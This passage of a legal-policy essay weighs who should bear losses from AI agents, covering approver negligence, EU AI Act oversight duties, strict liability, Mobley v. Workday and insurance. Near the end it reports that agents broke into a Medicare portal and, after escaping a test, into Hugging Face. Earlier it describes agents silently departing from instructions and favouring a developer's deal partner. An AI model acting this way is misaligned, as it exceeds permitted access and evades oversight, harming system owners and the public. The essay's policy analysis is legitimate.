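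Selbst's argument applies somewhat differently to an approver. A command to delete a database is much easier to understand than a pattern in an X-ray. An approver who fails to catch a harmful command probably lacked time or attention, or didn't know what the database contained, and a more interpretable model would not help much with those problems. Selbst treats the limits of human attention as a separate difficulty for negligence law, and for approvers it is usually more serious than the difficulty of interpreting the model.

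Htin proposes a different standard of care in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest. Htin starts from the premise that the Hand formula fails when the precaution is vigilance that no human can sustain. Courts are then likely to infer from the accident itself that somebody was careless.

Under Htin's proposal, a deployer would be negligent if it put a human in the loop without designing the job around human abilities. For example, a court that uses software to assess offenders might have judges record their own reasoning before they see the computer's score. Staff would also practice with cases in which the AI fails. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognized risk-management standard. The developer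 and the deployer would both have to monitor the system and report failures.

The duty on deployers is the most useful part of this, because it makes the company that sets the reviewer's pace responsible for that pace. The defense for developers is less convincing, because a developer could follow a risk-management standard and still sell an agent whose requests nobody can review properly. Htin would also call it a breach to use an opaque system in a high-stakes setting without aids to interpreting it, such as a display of the data that influenced it most. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A court would learn more by asking whether the company had measured how many bad requests its reviewers caught.

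### The EU's rules for overseers

Governments required human oversight of algorithms before AI agents existed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier to justify using faulty algorithms. Green proposed requiring agencies to show, before using an algorithm, evidence that their form of oversight works.

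The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes part of the way. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, who is usually the developer, must supply a system that people can oversee effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

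- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behavior;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use.

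These duties fall on companies, not on the individual overseer. A manager who had no power to stop an agent could cite Article 26 to show that her employer had failed her. But neither article specifies how much time overseers need or how many errors they should catch, although "support" could include time. Making people aware of automation bias also probably does not prevent it. Dissanayake's participants knew that the automatic checks were incomplete and still missed most of the hidden defects. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

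None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

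### Better ways to ask for approval

If people can't review everything properly, a company can ask them to review less. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the user a plan before the agent does anything consequential, and asking for confirmation of steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions in a similar way. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because users can review and undo the edits. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the software reviewer.

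Reserving approval for irreversible actions could save the reviewer a lot of time. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify about a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the reviewer would see about three of the 400 daily requests and have more than two hours for each. But a reversible action can still do a lot of damage before anyone reverses it, as in the 13-hour outage at Amazon. Reviewing fewer requests doesn't guarantee careful review either, since Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

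The effort required to say no also matters. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one of the AI's. These participants rejected fewer figures, and let more wrong ones through, than people who only had to click. Approving an agent's action typically takes one click, while refusing it may mean finding another way to do the job. A company could reduce this imbalance by making the approver type the name of a database before the agent deletes it.

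An agent's actions can also add up to something that no single request reveals. If an agent asks to make 300 payments of $95 over a month, each looks trivial, but a running total of $28,500 would be much harder to overlook. Some evidence suggests that people scrutinize whole plans more closely than single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. But they may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous.

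During a long task, an agent may fill a gap in its instructions with an assumption, or depart from them, without pointing this out to the user. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether monitoring software can find these choices and point to evidence the user can check. Such software could let an approver review a few important decisions instead of hundreds of steps, though the approver might still decide badly.

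Feedback may help reviewers catch more defects. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before they began the other three. The share of hidden defects they caught rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of this. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of a warning fades quickly.

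Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check. A company could likewise plant test requests that do nothing if a reviewer approves them. The reviewer with 400 requests a day would then see several bad ones every day instead of one a week, and the company would know how many of the planted ones the reviewer caught.

### Whether review would have helped Dana and Alice

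A measured catch rate could be important evidence in a case like Dana's. The customer might argue that her company should have required a person to approve every deletion. It would then have to prove that this person would probably have refused the request that destroyed its data. The customer could realistically prove this if reviewers doing the same job catch 70% of bad deletions, but not if they catch 14%. Anthropic still advises people to personally review its agent's high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is hard to reconcile with its test results, but the customer could cite it as evidence of what a careful company does.

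Dana never reviewed the deletion, because she had approved the agent's access weeks earlier. If the company had told her to review every request on top of her normal work, it could not fairly blame her for missing one bad request among thousands.

Alice asked to approve only the serious steps, which is roughly what the evidence supports. Most consumers would refuse a single, plainly worded request to break into another company's servers. But a request sent at midnight could have protected Z only if the software had forced the assistant to wait for Alice's answer, and Company Y was much better placed than Alice to build in that requirement.

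## Who should bear losses that nobody could foresee

Suppose Company Y had tested Alice's assistant thoroughly, Alice had given it sensible instructions and cloud provider Z had good security, but the assistant broke into Z's servers anyway. Nobody was careless, so a negligence claim would fail. IMDA's group accepted that this could happen, because safeguards for general-purpose agents still have limits, but it left open who should bear the loss. A legislature could leave the loss with the victims, or make the deployer, the developer or several companies together pay without proof of fault.

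### Leaving the loss with the victim

The traditional answer is that the loss lies where it falls, so Z and its customers would bear it. Oliver Wendell Holmes defended this default in *The Common Law* (1881), arguing that the state's "cumbrous and expensive machinery" should move a loss only if doing so brought a clear benefit. If lawyers and experts would cost $80,000 in a dispute over a $100,000 loss, the victim might do better to buy insurance. Z can insure itself against interruptions, and it knows better than anyone else what an hour of downtime would cost. The default also lets people try a new technology without paying for accidents they could not have prevented.

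This result is harder to defend to Z's customers, who gained nothing from Alice's assistant and could not have known it existed. If strangers bear part of the cost of AI agents, the companies that profit from the agents will also use them more than if those companies had to pay the full cost themselves.

### Making the deployer pay

A deployer chooses the agent's job, decides what it can access and keeps the profit. Victims can usually identify the deployer, even if they don't know who trained the model. Statutory vicarious liability would make the deployer pay when a human employee would have been liable for the same act. A strict liability rule would also cover accidents that no careful employee could have avoided.

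That could discourage companies from using agents that are safer than people. Suppose a clerk's work causes $5,000 of careless harm a year, which the employer pays for, and $6,000 of blameless harm, which the victims bear. An agent doing the same work causes $8,000 of total harm. If the company had to pay for all the harm the agent caused, replacing the clerk would reduce total harm by $3,000 but raise the company's bill from $5,000 to $8,000. A legislature could avoid this by applying the same strict rule to the clerk's work, but few legislatures would want to change employers' liability that much.

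### Making the developer pay

The developer is better placed to change how the agent behaves, and it can spread the cost of accidents over many customers. If 100 million tasks a year led to 5,000 harmful incidents at an average of $50,000 each, the cost would be $250 million, or $2.50 a task, which the developer could add to its prices. Victims' compensation would then not depend on whether a particular deployer could pay.

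But an average price doesn't reflect large differences in risk. Resetting a password is much safer than changing a production system, and a developer may not know which of these its customer is doing. If everyone pays $2.50, careful customers subsidize reckless ones, which is a good reason for deployers to bear some of the cost too.

English law already exposes developers to some of this risk. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers a developer more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. The taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". That exception covers most cases in which nobody was at fault. Legal IT Insider's *AI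 liability clarified?* also reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. Mishcon de Reya explains that English courts can sometimes relax the requirement to prove causation when several parties have contributed to the harm, but each defendant must still have breached a duty.

A developer may also influence an agent while it works for someone else. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because this influence is persistent but partly hidden. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the phrase more broadly, to include platforms and advertisers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it from another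 seller for $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

The company arranged the deal, so the extra $25 was not an accident. But the example weakens the argument that the user alone should answer for the agent because the agent acts only for the user. Lee argues that agency law currently lacks the tools to deal with shadow principals, and would adapt the law rather than abandon it. Shadow principals have only partial influence, which is a better reason for making developers bear some of the losses than for making them bear all of them.

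### The EU's product liability rules

The EU has gone further than England or Singapore in making developers pay without proof of carelessness. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers AI systems that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but the technical evidence makes it excessively difficult to prove.

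A developer cannot escape liability just because the agent surprised it. Under the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a manufacturer that designs a product able to behave unexpectedly remains liable for the harm this causes. The developer has a defense if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, though EU countries may restrict it for some products. A dangerous tendency that better tests would have revealed counts as discoverable, even if the developer never ran those tests.

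The directive's main weakness for victims of AI agents is the damage it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property other than the product itself, unless the property is used only for professional purposes;
- the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes.

A person whose AI assistant deleted family photographs could therefore have a claim, but nobody in Alice's or Dana's case would. Z has no claim because it is a company. Its customers lost money because their data leaked, and the directive does not compensate a purely financial loss or a breach of privacy on its own. Dana's customer has no claim because the lost data was business data.

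The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people bring claims based on fault by requiring disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, which would have made it easier to find out whether somebody was at fault. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The proposal would not have helped if nobody was at fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims for purely financial loss depend on each country's own law.

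### The economic case for modest reform

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that AI needs a new system of liability. Herbosch asks which rules would most benefit society and finds that AI mostly resembles traditional products. Distinctive problems arise mainly with very complex systems and with systems that also benefit people other than the buyer. For example, a careful delivery robot protects pedestrians who don't pay for it. If its maker had to pay for every accident but could not charge for that protection, it might sell too few robots.

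Herbosch compares the difficulty of proving what an AI system caused to the difficulty of proving causation in medical malpractice cases, where a patient might have got worse even with proper treatment. Courts have found ways to deal with that uncertainty. Herbosch would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In the United States, a company is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, but many states require a claimant who says a product's design is defective to show that a reasonable alternative design was available.

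This would be a useful reform, but a victim would still have to identify what was wrong with the data. Some members of IMDA's group thought this could be nearly impossible, because there is no fixed rule for how many examples a model needs or how varied they should be. An agent might also misbehave even if its data was adequate. Herbosch's reforms are therefore more promising for harm caused by hidden faults than for harm that was nobody's fault.

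### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American lawsuit is testing whether an AI vendor can be liable for decisions its customers hand over to it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and got none of them, as Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*. He was often rejected within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

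Federal discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was such an agent because employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. The alleged agent was the company, so the judge did not have to treat software as a legal person. She distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out older applicants. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving claims that Workday's software disadvantaged protected groups, which do not require proof of intent.

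The case is still far from a final decision, and no court has found that Workday discriminated. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed older applicants across the country to join a collective claim. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order the disclosure of two kinds of evidence the plaintiffs wanted (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The following month a judge refused to dismiss the claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). In July, while the parties were still gathering evidence, the court refused to allow an early appeal (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). Workday told ITPro that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

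Chang proposes asking who really has the power to decide. A vendor would be the employer's agent if recruiters were formally free to reject its recommendations but almost never did. This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because a human who approves nearly everything would make the vendor more responsible. Since October 2025, California's employment rules have similarly defined an agent as anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions, including with an automated system. The agreement among the judge, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers is weaker evidence for the theory than Chang takes it to be, because the regulators finished their rules after the judge's order and the lawyers are paid to argue for Mobley.

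Even if Mobley wins, the decision would not directly help a customer whose data an AI agent had deleted, because the words "any agent" come from discrimination statutes and negligence law has no equivalent phrase.

### Sharing the loss

IMDA's group considered making a defined set of companies jointly and strictly liable. A victim could claim the whole loss from the model developer, the system provider or the deployer, and whichever company paid could recover part of it from the others, based partly on how much control each had. Working out each company's share could take a long time, so the law could make one company pay first, chosen because it had enough money or was closest to the harm. British insurers already pay first for injuries that self-driving cars cause.

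Suppose Z lost $300,000 in the break-in and its customers lost $100,000. If Company Y had to pay first, it would pay the victims $400,000 without waiting for experts to agree on what had gone wrong. If a court later assigned 60% of the loss to the model developer, Y would recover $240,000 and bear the remaining $160,000. Y, not the victims, would bear the risk that the model developer could not pay.

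Some members of the group worried about moral hazard, which is people taking less care when somebody else pays for the consequences. Users might supervise their agents less, but the law can address this simply by letting the company that paid recover from a user who was careless. Companies might also see no point in testing if careful and careless companies were equally liable. This worry is exaggerated, because a company whose agents cause fewer accidents will pay less even under strict liability.

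Others worried that liability would be open-ended because an agent, unlike a defective toaster that burns down a house, can harm people on any system it reaches. A company that could not estimate its exposure might stay out of the market. Courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for things like explosives and reservoirs, and members disagreed about whether agents belong in that category.

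The group suggested several limits. Strict liability could apply only to high-risk uses or to products for consumers, or it could have a cap. With a cap of $250,000 per incident, Z would receive $187,500 and its customers $62,500 if they shared the money in proportion to their losses, and they would bear the remaining $150,000. Strict liability could instead cover only victims one "hop" from the agent. Z would then receive its full $300,000, but its customers, who are two hops away, would receive nothing. That seems to protect the wrong party, since Z can insure itself more easily than its customers can.

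Airline law has a better kind of cap. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must compensate passengers injured in an accident on an international flight, up to about $200,000 each, even if nobody proves it was at fault. Above that amount, the airline can avoid liability by proving that it was not negligent. A similar rule for AI agents would guarantee victims a modest payment for accidents while keeping full liability for carelessness.

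### What contracts and insurance change

Companies can agree in advance who will pay for a loss. A company whose agents buy supplies, and whose staff review the purchases weekly, might negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. IMDA's group thought contracts were an efficient way to divide risk, but worried about people who can't negotiate. Each supplier can warn that agents behave unexpectedly and pass the risk to the next company, until the risk reaches the user.

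A cap on liability can have the same effect. Dana's company might pay the developer $30,000 a year under a contract that limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If the company then pays a customer $200,000, it can recover at most $30,000 from the developer and must absorb the other $170,000, however much the developer contributed to the loss.

An employer may then adopt a policy that makes employees answerable for whatever their agents do. The policy gives the employer grounds for discipline, and perhaps evidence for a claim like the one in *Lister*, but it should not make a careful employee pay for an accident. In California, an employee cannot sign away the statutory right to reimbursement for losses incurred at work.

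Under Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, a business can't make a consumer reimburse it for its own negligence or breach of contract unless the contract term requiring this is reasonable. But if a new law made the business strictly liable, it could argue that this protection didn't apply, because its liability didn't arise from negligence or breach. A statute that introduces strict liability should therefore expressly prevent businesses from passing the cost to consumers.

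Insurance could make these costs more predictable, though some insurers are moving to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professionals. Even without these clauses, a standard American general liability policy covers damage to tangible property, which does not include electronic data. Dana's company would need professional or cyber insurance instead, and would have to check that the policy covers mistakes by the company's own software as well as attacks by outsiders.

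Specialist policies are also available. In 2025 the startup Armilla launched one with insurers at Lloyd's of London. It pays if an AI tool performs worse than the insurer initially expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. It might not cover the loss if an agent works as well as ever and then does one disastrous thing. And any liability insurance pays only when the insured is liable, so Y's policy will pay nothing if the law leaves the loss with Z.

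### When the developer runs the agent

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, twelve weeks later. The model had been working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

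In this case OpenAI had both built the model and run it, so no customer had chosen a dangerous use or accepted a disclaimer, and no separate deployer could share the cost. OpenAI also had the best access to the model's test results and the records of what the agent did. Anyone who authorized the agent would have worked for OpenAI, so the public had little reason to care which employee it was.

Australia would still have trouble recovering much money through an ordinary negligence claim. It would have to prove carelessness, and its loss may consist mainly of the cost of investigating. If OpenAI knew about the intrusion for much of the twelve weeks, the delay could be a separate human failing, even if nobody could have foreseen the intrusion. But Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also revealed delays in Canberra. Information Age's *Experts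 say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports a demand for stronger action against the company.

Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* reports that OpenAI disclosed another such incident in July, in which an agent escaped from a controlled test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without direct human instruction. Developers now know that such break-ins can happen, so some losses that seem to require a new strict liability rule may become ordinary negligence cases.

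### Who would pay for Alice's and Dana's agents

The table assumes that nobody was careless and that no contract changes the result.

| Rule | Alice's agent breaks into Z's servers | Dana's company's agent deletes a customer's data |
|---|---|---|
| The loss lies where it falls | Z and its customers bear $400,000 | The customer bears $200,000 |
| The deployer pays | Y, if the law treats it as the deployer; otherwise possibly Alice | Dana's company |
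| The developer pays | Y or the model developer | The outside developer |
| Companies share, and one pays first | Y pays, then claims a share from the model developer | Dana's company pays, then claims a share from the developer |
| The EU directive applies | The victims bear the loss | The customer bears the loss |

Alice is at risk only if the law makes deployers pay and doesn't define "deployer" carefully. IMDA's group briefly considered treating her as a deployer because she set the agent's goal and limits, but most members preferred to call her a user. A strict rule should also treat her as a user. Dana would owe the customer nothing under any of these rules.

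Shared liability, with Y paying first, is the best answer in Alice's case. Z's customers had no contract with Y and no chance to protect themselves from its product. Y can charge its users for the risk, insure at least part of it and demand better terms from the model developer. A cap like the airlines' would keep liability for a blameless accident within limits that an insurer could price.

The case for a new rule is weaker for Dana's customer, which is a business with a contract. It could have negotiated a promise that the company would restore lost data or pay for it, and it could have kept its own copy. If it accepted a lower price for bearing that risk, a strict rule would give it protection it had chosen not to buy. A small customer that had to accept the company's standard terms has a stronger claim to legal protection.
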